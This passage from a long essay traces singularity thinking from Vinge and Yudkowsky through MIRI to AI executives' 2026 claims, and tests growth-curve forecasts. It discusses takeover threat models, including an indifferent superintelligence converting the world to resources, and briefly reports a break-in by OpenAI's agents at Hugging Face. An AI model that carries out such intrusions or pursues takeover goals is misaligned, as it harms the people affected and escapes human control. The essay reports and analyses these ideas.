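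When Vinge joined the discussion, he reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technology kept advancing for another few years, and it would produce kinds of progress harder to understand than those of the past. Asked for odds, he ranked a very sudden takeoff among networks of small computers as most likely, followed by no singularity at all because people never learned to manage complex software. Hanson then gave up. He wrote that he had tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's analysis and had found that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Another member wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the singularity appears to a mathematician, an economist and a nanotechnologist, and each describes it in the terms of his own profession.

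### "I, personally, think I can do it"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the parody, was then nineteen and largely self-taught. He had decided what to do with his life when he read Vinge's novella *True Names*, and he wrote his first essay on the singularity, "Staring into the Singularity", in 1996. In his contribution to Hanson's collection, he warned readers that if the singularity and humanity came into conflict, he would side with the singularity. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", a date he called a target and not a prediction.

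On the list he was more specific. With computers as powerful as a brain and something like the Manhattan Project behind him, he thought he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. With only existing computers, he thought he would need about ten years. He said in Finney and colleagues' exchange that he expected all this to happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He is among the clearest cases of a believer who assumed he knew how to build a mind. His confidence was not typical of the list, though. Hanson suspected that progress in AI depended on many small insights that take years to accumulate.

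Yudkowsky then began to organise. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records four steps in the first seven months of 2000. On 1 January he published "The Singularitarian Principles", which asked adherents to work for a singularity as well as believe in one. A new email list followed in February, and a design document called "Coding a Transhuman AI" in May. On 27 July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met through the Extropians.

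The Atkinses provided the organisation's first funding, and its original purpose was to speed up the development of AI, according to the encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Another entry, *Singularity Institute* (2011), says that it worked mainly over the internet at first and relied on contributions from transhumanists and futurists. In July 2001 it launched a project to create a programming language called Flare. By 2011 the people associated with it included Bostrom, the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey and the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who became one of its main donors.

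### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Within about two years of founding an institute to hasten superintelligence, Yudkowsky had concluded that his own design would have killed everyone. He told the story in a series of essays in September 2008, in which he writes about his younger selves as if they were other people, with names like Eliezer1997. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says that he can hardly bear to read his old writing, isn't sure of the order of events, and has already been corrected once by people who were there. But his posts from 1998 confirm how he thought before the change.

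In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs the argument that had convinced him in 1997:

1. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or nothing matters.
2. If nothing matters, all choices are equally good, so that possibility can't count in favour of any of them and may be ignored.
3. People should therefore act as if something matters, even though they don't know what it is.
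4. Philosophers have failed to find out in 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans, and people should build a superintelligence to solve it.
5. Anyone who objects that the machine would wipe out humanity must mean either that this would be right, or that nothing is right, in which case the objection has no force.

The second step is an expected-value calculation. Let p be the probability that something matters, and let D be how much better one choice is than another if it does. The expected difference between the two choices is pD + (1 − p) × 0 = pD. For any p above zero, however small, the choice that is better if something matters therefore has the higher expected value. This step is sound, given his assumption that "nothing matters" means a value of zero for everything.

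The fifth step fails because it leaves out the possibility of a machine that is extremely intelligent and has no interest in what is right. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing it, that any sufficiently intelligent mind will feel compelled to do what is right. He had also seen no need to define "intelligence" or "meaning", since others had tried and got it wrong. He suspected at the time that morality, consciousness and the existence of the universe were linked mysteries involving physics that humans couldn't grasp. He believed that he could safely build a mind without understanding everything about minds, and he treated his ignorance about morality as a reason to hurry. He also wanted to hurry because he feared that somebody would develop weapons based on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, before a superintelligence existed to prevent a catastrophe.

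Until 2000 Yudkowsky would have welcomed superintelligence made by any method, and preferably by all methods at once. Then he began to consider what an AI should do in the unlikely event that nothing mattered, and started work on giving it a morality as a fallback. This led to "Friendly AI", his name for AI designed to act benevolently. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the features such a mind would need. But he treated friendliness as a precaution and changed his plans very little. The Institute still meant to start writing code as soon as it had enough money.

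He places the real break in 2002. He had written a long chapter on general intelligence, and a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his proposed AI was too much like a human mind. He answered that engineers could not build a completely alien mind, because they wouldn't understand it while putting it together. A science-fiction story he was trying to write changed his view. The plot involved a physical effect that forced a certain outcome, and therefore the earlier events that led to it. The effect did not think or evolve. Until then he had known of two things that could produce improbable, well-designed results, human intelligence and natural selection, and he had thought of them as opposites. The third example led him to see each of them as what he called an optimization process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

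On this view, intelligence has no built-in direction. A machine needs a model that connects actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. With a different ranking, the same machinery would steer the world somewhere else. When he applied this to his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. Presumably a machine told to prepare for an unknown purpose would keep preparing.

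Yudkowsky could have encountered the idea earlier. In Hanson's 1998 collection, which also contains Yudkowsky's declaration of allegiance, Bostrom wrote that there was nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to make as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one. Yudkowsky realized four years later that he had been planning something similar.

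He then had to admit that he was not ready to build anything. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that people who hoped to create AGI respected those who had code, or who said they needed only funding to write some, but not someone who said that he didn't yet know how. He also gave up the argument from competition, which he had used much as Vinge did. When people told him that careless researchers would win if careful ones delayed, he now answered that being the best of the available candidates is no protection if even the best is not good enough.

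Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments below *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who waited for it was unlikely to be first. Another reader replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. A third, much ruder, compared Yudkowsky to someone who plans to think about the Great American Novel all his life and then write it, and added that nobody can refute a position that never produces anything to test. This last objection has some force, because Yudkowsky had dropped his testable claim that he could build a superintelligence soon. He still believed that somebody would build one, and now also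 believed that it would probably be fatal, which could be tested only by building one and, if he was right, people would probably not survive the test.

### A bestseller, a conference and a university

Most people encountered a different version of the singularity in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Kurzweil defined a singularitarian as anyone who understood the singularity and had reflected on what it meant for their own life, so a reader could become one without joining or building anything. By 2011 *The New Yorker* was describing the singularity as something Kurzweil talked about, and the passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction doesn't mention Vinge.

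Yudkowsky disliked being associated with Kurzweil. The journalist John Horgan recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that their 2008 interview went badly because Horgan had taken Yudkowsky for Kurzweil's disciple. On his website, Yudkowsky says that the word "singularity" has picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations", that his kind of singularity has little to do with the steady improvement of computer chips, and that readers should forget the word.

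The two camps still appeared together at the Singularity Summit, which the Institute held yearly from 2006 to 2012, beginning at Stanford University. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thiel all spoke there, along with sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. It granted no degrees, but ran courses for entrepreneurs and executives on how to use fast-improving technologies against the world's large problems. A student could take every course without hearing that the Institute expected disaster by default. The university was funded by fees and corporate sponsors, and the Institute by donations from people who feared what those technologies might lead to.

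The Institute also had critics who took its subject seriously. One was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build AGI and had worked with the Institute. In 2010 he used the name "Scary Idea" for the Institute's belief that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proof of its friendliness would very probably end the human race. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, he accepted that AGI might threaten human existence. But he said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the matter and had found no clear argument for the stronger claim, so he had to construct one himself to criticise it.

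Two years later Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a group that advises donors, concluded in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the Institute did not have a well-argued case that its work was beneficial and important. He too had to write his own summary of its views, because the Institute had published hundreds of essays but no standard statement of its argument that an outsider could check. Karnofsky later changed his mind about how important the subject was. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy, the foundation he helped to set up, had given the Institute more than $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

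The Singularity Institute, which had done most to turn singularitarians into a movement, no longer wanted to be known by the word "Singularity". It passed the Singularity Summit and the brand to Singularity University, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### The quarrel over legitimacy

Universities came to the subject late. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016) describes how the computer scientist Amnon Eden and others tried to get it a fair hearing. When Eden started to study the singularity, he couldn't judge the attacks on it because it was unclear which claims the critics were attacking. He organised sessions at two European conferences on computing and philosophy, in Barcelona in 2009 and in Munich in 2010. Researchers from the Singularity Institute took part, and some speakers compared a possible AI arms race with the Cold War. David Chalmers's 2010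 paper brought the argument to professional philosophers.

Eden reports that no speaker at the sessions thought people should ignore the risks of AI. That is weak evidence about academic opinion, because people who thought the subject worthless had little reason to attend. The book that followed, *Singularity Hypotheses*, was a better test. Eden and three co-editors invited opponents as well as supporters, and printed a short rebuttal by a known critic after each essay. The essays were ready by early 2012, and Springer published the volume the next year. One of its four parts was devoted to the critics, some of whom regarded the singularity as a religious idea.

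Eden drew a definition from the exchange. He says careful accounts of a singularity in this century combine superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity in human history. He also separates two scenarios that he thinks journalists constantly confuse, one in which AI threatens human existence and another in which people enhance themselves and escape disease and old age. The distinction is useful, but it pairs machines with disaster and enhancement with happiness too neatly. Vinge feared enhanced humans as well as machines, and in 1998 Yudkowsky wanted the machines built.

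Eden's main complaint was that critics denied the debate was legitimate at all. They attacked film plots about malevolent robots, while serious writers worried about machines that were indifferent to people. He had a point, since showing that a film is implausible does not refute Good's argument. But his own history would not have reassured a sceptic. He presents the sentence in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann as a forecast by von Neumann. He also says Turing expected machines of average human intelligence by 2050, but Turing's prediction, made in 1950, was about a five-minute conversation and looked about fifty years ahead.

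The criticism Eden found most powerful came from Eric Chaisson, a physicist who did not dispute the subject's legitimacy. Chaisson measures the complexity of galaxies, living things and machines by the energy that flows through each gram of them per second, and he finds that this figure has risen faster and faster over cosmic history. He accepts that something more intelligent than people may come next, but he sees no reason to think that this step would matter more than the many earlier ones.

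## Why do the heads of AI companies now say the singularity has begun?

While academics argued about whether the singularity was a respectable subject, people who already believed in it were founding AI companies. By the summer of 2026, the heads of several large ones were saying that it had begun or was close. They had striking new evidence of what AI could do, but they didn't all mean the same thing by "singularity".

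### From the summit to the laboratory

DeepMind came most directly out of the singularity circle. Shane Legg, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008, has said that in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he began to expect human-level AI. He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010 and used the occasion to approach Peter Thiel. Hassabis recalls getting Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Thiel's fund invested early, as did Elon Musk and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the Singularity Institute.

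OpenAI's founders acted partly out of fear that DeepMind and its new owner, Google, would build AGI alone. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought the Institute's worries to a general audience. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* calls the book required reading in Silicon Valley and quotes Musk's tweet that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book. That December he, Musk and others announced OpenAI, with Thiel among the donors. By 2023 Yudkowsky wanted AI development stopped, but Altman tweeted that year that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind to get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

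The same few people financed both the warnings about superintelligence and the companies trying to build it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz also invested early, and his fortune pays for Open Philanthropy, which had supported both the Institute and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

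### Altman's smooth curve

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon image comes from Vinge, but Altman went on to describe what lies beyond it. He expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026 and robots to do real-world tasks in 2027, and he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also borrowed from Good when he described AI tools helping researchers build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he added that this is different from a system autonomously rewriting its own code.

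Most of the essay belongs to the accelerating change school. Altman says the singularity happens "bit by bit", along a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But a curve like that has no takeoff point. Something that grows by 25 percent a year grows about ninefold in any decade, whenever the decade starts. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this objection in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, arguing that the feeling of standing at a critical point is no evidence, because people would have it anywhere on an exponential curve. To show that a takeoff had started, Altman would need to show that the percentage rate of growth was itself rising. AI that does a decade's research in a year, which he mentions, could raise that rate, but in June 2025 it was still a hope.

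Altman's dated forecasts are easier to test, and the first came true. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that in July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. Altman also drew criticism from people who fear AI more than he does. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi thanked him for setting out his views, then accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

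### Foothills, and a summit in July

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, according to *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026). Hassabis said he used "the singularity" to mean "the era that we're in", and cited AI agents that were starting to work, better coding, and faster progress in parts of science and mathematics.

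This definition doesn't quite fit his metaphor, because foothills come before the mountain. He was clearer at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), where he predicted that people would realise in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills. The mountain is AGI, which he thought could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he estimated that AGI was four years away or less. His claim is about accelerating change, and it will have proved wrong if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s.

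Musk said much less that can be tested. On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" on X, without saying which sense he meant. He was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Musk had said much the same in January, and as far back as 2017. If Musk already believed it in 2017, the events of July 2026 can't have been his reason.

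Three days later, on the *Relentless* podcast, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed his own statement. Russell told Business Insider that only a month earlier Altman had expected AI to be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If the singularity is Good's intelligence explosion, Altman had put it at least a year and a half away.

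Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity". According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), he prefers "the AI exponential", which implies rapid growth but not a break in history.

### The singularity as a business plan

The payments company Stripe, run by the brothers Patrick and John Collison, gave the most precise date. In a letter to investors on 19 August, the Collisons wrote, "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe, 2026). They called the term fuzzy and overworked, and used it to mean a large inflection in long-run trends, such as a huge increase in the creation of new firms.

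Here "singularity" means accelerating change, without any superhuman mind. Anyone can check this claim by counting new firms, and a return to the old trend would be evidence against it. But if AI makes it cheap to start a company, the number of companies may jump while the amount they produce hardly changes. Stripe's customers are also a poor sample of the economy because, as the Collisons acknowledged, innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe.

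They invited investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times today's. Growth of 3 percent a year would produce that in 78 years without a singularity, so how soon it happens matters more than the size. The letter also announced the purchase of OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the price at more than $8 billion. The letter presented the singularity as a reason for Stripe to stay private.

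### Jack Clark at the IMF

The fullest argument came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. On 17 October he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the IMF meetings in Bangkok and told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers, "The singularity is here." In the text of the lecture, in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) quotes Vinge and defines the singularity as an increase in the pace of science and technology so drastic that people struggle to keep up. He gives an example in a later issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 482*, where he writes that people may spend tens or hundreds of times as long understanding AI's mathematics papers as the machines spent producing them.

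His argument in Bangkok went roughly as follows:

1. For half a century the number of researchers has grown while research productivity has fallen, because good ideas are getting harder to find.
2. AI systems can now do work at the frontier of several sciences, and often a single model does all of it.
3. Frontier science demands creativity, so systems that succeed at it should succeed in many other fields, including AI research.
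4. Training a human scientist takes many years, but a company can copy an AI system immediately, as often as its computers allow. The world's 10 million scientists could direct a billion virtual ones.
5. More researchers will find more ideas, and new ideas drive growth, so science and the economy will speed up.

Clark gives strong evidence, mostly for the second step. He listed viruses that biologists had designed with AI and AI solutions to longstanding mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem. On FrontierMath, a set of hard problems written by mathematicians to test AI, the best score rose from 2 percent in November 2024 to 94 percent. His best example is TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties. When the examiners looked into its mistakes, the model kept marking some of the official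 answers as wrong, and in several cases the physicists who had supplied those answers found subtle errors in their own calculations. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

The fifth step is weaker because, as Clark himself says, the world has too few laboratories, and having many new drugs is of little use if doctors can test only a handful. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous but does not speed up the experiments, the project goes only twice as fast, however many virtual scientists work on it. Clark therefore wants governments to build laboratories and robots, so the acceleration he describes depends partly on decisions they have not yet made.

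Clark also moves quickly from what AI can do to what has begun. His evidence shows machines doing research that once needed experts, but he expects science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". He doesn't think Good's loop has closed either. Shortly before the lecture, he wrote that full recursive self-improvement would probably become possible in 2027, a year earlier than he had thought. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, gives a similar timeline in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He expects much faster progress within a year or two, once AI starts to automate AI research.

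Economic growth would be a fair test of Clark's claim. He mentioned a scenario from Anthropic's modelling in which US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks autonomously and spreads quickly. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* puts current output at $30.77 trillion, so the scenario requires growth of more than 9 percent a year for four years.

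If investors expected that, interest rates should rise, because people who expect to be much richer save less and companies borrow more. In Fortune (2026), the economist Basil Halperin gives the rule of thumb that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Growth of 10 percent would bring real rates near 10 percent. They have risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, a large increase that still leaves them well below 10 percent. Investors may be wrong, since they have no earlier singularity to learn from.

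### Would anyone notice?

Marcus complained in July that none of the executives had defined the word, so he tried several definitions himself. The merger of people and machines that Kurzweil expects had not happened, and people could still switch AI off. To test Good's sense of the word, he used ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including Oscar-calibre screenplays, legal briefs without invented cases and Nobel-calibre discoveries. By his count, AI could do no more than two. That count predates the results that Clark described in October. The larger problem is that the list tests whether a machine is as good as the best people at nearly everything. That is a reasonable standard for Good's ultraintelligent machine, but an AI could transform research without meeting it.

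Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object that today's models cannot improve themselves at all. Training sets a model's internal numbers, or weights, and using the model does not change them. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), they point out that the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from it and was exactly the same afterwards. This counters the idea that the model was waking up, but not Good's argument, in which a machine designs a better machine and need not alter itself. Riemer and Peter also observe that people still start every round of training. This matters more, because repeated improvement cannot escape human control if each round needs a person to start it.

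They also deny that humans and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This makes it hard to say that AI has "surpassed" humanity. But an intelligence explosion requires machines to be good at one specific task, designing better AI, and measuring that doesn't require a general scale of intelligence.

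In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Bostrom likened the singularity to falling into a black hole. The traveller crosses the event horizon and can never return, yet "everything still seems the same as before". If he is right, ordinary life in 2026 is not evidence for or against the executives' claim that the singularity has begun, and Altman and Musk are no better able than anyone else to notice the change. A physicist can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass, but nobody has an equation for when the singularity begins. Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning from experience. He compared them to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

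### Who gains from saying so?

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, published his explanation in December 2025, before most of these declarations. He argues that predictions of superintelligence are a strategy for power. Executives who warn of a catastrophe, he says, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it, which helps them justify huge investment and little outside control. Talk of distant dangers also draws attention away from present harms, such as software that sets the pace of warehouse work and the trauma of the people who filter violent content for AI companies. He adds that the prediction helps to fulfil itself, because money and researchers go where AGI seems near. His main example is OpenAI's attempt to fire Altman in November 2023. The board tried to restrain Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff,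 and he was back within days.

The episode shows that investors and employees had more power than the board, but not that Altman faked his beliefs. O'Sullivan says that talk of superintelligence serves companies that want minimal regulation, yet Clark asked the IMF audience for "unusual and serious rules" and for restraint in developing AI. The White House has accused Anthropic of the opposite, scaremongering to win rules that would hurt its competitors, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. If calls for regulation and resistance to it both count as self-interest, no statement by an executive could refute O'Sullivan's theory.

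Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, makes a similar accusation. He suggested in July that people who speculate about the singularity often want to seem intellectually superior, TechCentral.ie reported. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), he says that companies were stoking fears about cybersecurity because they had products to launch: "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" But Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, and public alarm could cost him business. He had also made a grand announcement of his own in March, when he said that AGI had already arrived, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*

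The usual reply is that the speakers believed all this before they had anything to sell, which is true of some of them. Legg expected human-level AI about nine years before he co-founded DeepMind. Altman wrote about superhuman machines ten months before OpenAI was announced, when forecasting AGI was more likely to embarrass a businessman than to make him rich. The reply doesn't apply to the Collisons, who built a payments company before they announced the singularity.

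The executives' early belief is good evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't explain why they are speaking now. Hassabis spoke at a product launch, and Clark spoke while Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić*. Their early belief also makes their agreement less impressive, because the people who founded companies to build AGI were those who already expected it soon, and they took money from investors who expected the same.

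## Have the growth curves and the dated forecasts held up?

Many older predictions of a singularity included a growth curve or a date, which makes them easier to check than an executive's statement that the singularity has begun.

### A doomsday for population

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published an article by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, starting from the time of Christ, and fitted a hyperbola to them. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) reproduces their constants:

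N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. Yakovenko (2025) says in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The day still fits the calculation, since 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls in mid-November. The three authors gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way.

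They chose a hyperbola because people, unlike animals competing in a limited space, can talk to one another and cooperate against nature. Crowding slows the animals' growth, but a larger human population might keep its members alive more successfully and grow at a faster percentage rate. They also calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his own time, could have found the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

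| Middle of the year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For the first thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By 2025, however, the formula's prediction was sixteen times the actual population.

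The population's growth rate departed from the curve before its size did. On the curve, annual growth is roughly one divided by the number of years left until the population becomes infinite, which gives about 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 72 percent in the middle of 2025. Actual growth peaked at about 2 percent in the late 1960s and is now below 1 percent. This helps to explain why writers date the break so differently. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates its beginning to within a few years of the 1960 article, while Yakovenko, who fits a slightly different hyperbola, sees a break only after 2000.

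The formula stopped fitting because people began to have fewer children. Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts for businesses, attributes this to rising living standards, which gave people other things they preferred to do. The formula had no term for that effect. It included wealth and cooperation only as causes of more growth, as they had been when their main benefit was fewer deaths. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted governments to limit families to little more than two children, but most of the decline happened without such controls.

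Yakovenko finds that the hyperbola describes world population only from about 1700 to 2000, and his revised curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of going to infinity. That peak seems too low. His own figure for 2023 is 8.06 billion, and the world has been adding roughly 70 million people a year, which takes it past his peak by about 2026.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that each stage of evolution, including the evolution of technology, builds on the products of the last, so the pace of change grows exponentially. In his 2005 book he wrote that the rate of "paradigm shifts", meaning changes of basic technical approach, doubles every ten years, and that the power of information technology doubles about every year.

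The best-known consequence is Kurzweil's forecast that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. If that rate doubles every decade for a century, the total is about 15,000 years, so his round number is fair. The same arithmetic gives about 14 years of progress at the 2000 rate for the whole twentieth century, compared with Kurzweil's figure of 20.

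Progress can't have doubled every decade throughout history. At that rate, progress a thousand years ago would have been about 10^30 times slower than today, and medieval people would have had no chance of inventing anything. The doubling time must once have been much longer, and Kurzweil does say that the exponent itself often grows.

Kurzweil's evidence for the long run is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a milestone, such as the first cells, spoken language or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the first cells, while the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold change in time, and the points fall close to a straight line.

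### Who picked the milestones?

Anyone can produce such a line by listing a few events from each tenfold stretch of the past. If the events happened 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps are 900 and 90 years, and the points lie exactly on a straight line. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), argues that people who make lists do something like this without meaning to, by anchoring the list at the present day and spacing events further apart as they go back.

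Milestones that arrived at a steady rate would form a level band on logarithmic axes, so the axes alone don't create the slope. But they do make a rough pattern look exact. The wait between one milestone and the next can't be longer than the time from the earlier one to the present, so no point can lie above the diagonal. And on a chart covering ten powers of ten, an error of a factor of two is barely visible.

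In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) fitted an equation to one version of Kurzweil's data, a list of 28 milestones compiled by Modis. He found that the number of milestones per year is about 2 divided by the number of years left until 2029. The fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.999 (at 1, the curve would account for all the variation). This curve is a hyperbola, and Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential.

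The fit is less impressive than it looks. If each gap between milestones is about half the time remaining, the list must contain roughly three milestones for every tenfold stretch of time, which matches its 28 milestones over nearly nine such stretches. An author who recalls steadily fewer events the further back they lie would produce the same equation, with an infinity close to the date of writing. Korotayev also analysed a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently, and got 2027. The agreement may reflect a real pattern or the same habit of memory. Korotayev himself expects no explosion and reads the date as the point where the pace of change begins to slow.

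Kurzweil ended his line about thirty years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the waiting time fell to zero immediately. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that the chart would have indicated "now" whenever somebody drew it, and that Benjamin Franklin could have made the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Franklin died in 1790, but this doesn't affect the argument. Von Foerster's hyperbola did better on this test, because observers in different centuries would have converged on one date.

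Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because one cannot extend a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. He wrote that the chart shows only that change has accelerated. He accepted that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but said that its effects differ from point to point. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, but its growth from 10 million to 80 million had much larger consequences, even though the curve had the same shape.

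The internet example is a good answer to Kelly's claim that the whole idea is meaningless, because it shows that a smooth curve can cross a threshold that matters. But if we accept this reply, we can't use the chart to set dates, so the 2045 forecast has to rest on Kurzweil's figures for computing.

### Fifteen lists

Kurzweil answers the charge of selection by arguing that the line does not depend on his own choice of events. He plotted fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The points scatter more, but they follow the same slope.

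Modis collected most of these lists and later became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, admits that only twelve of the fifteen were independent. One reached him without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses. A third was an assignment a biology professor posted online for his class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century with its own dates.

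Twelve lists are still enough to show that the pattern doesn't depend on one person's choice of milestones. They can't rule out a bias shared by all the authors, who wrote in the late twentieth century or soon after. Modis acknowledges this in an afterthought to his essay. People remember recent events better than remote ones, and he thinks this alone "would suffice to explain" the pattern. He had just heard someone propose Facebook as a milestone equal to the internet, and he wondered whether anyone in a thousand years would know what either was. Lists drawn up in 1800 or 1900 would be a much better test than another fifteen modern ones.

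Kurzweil's shorter curves also have a selection problem. The LessWrong *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* accepts that computer memory, processor speed and genetic databases grew exponentially, but criticizes him for leaving out the many technologies that did not.

### Modis's S-curves

Modis thinks that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. In the simplest case, the logistic curve, growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow:

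dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

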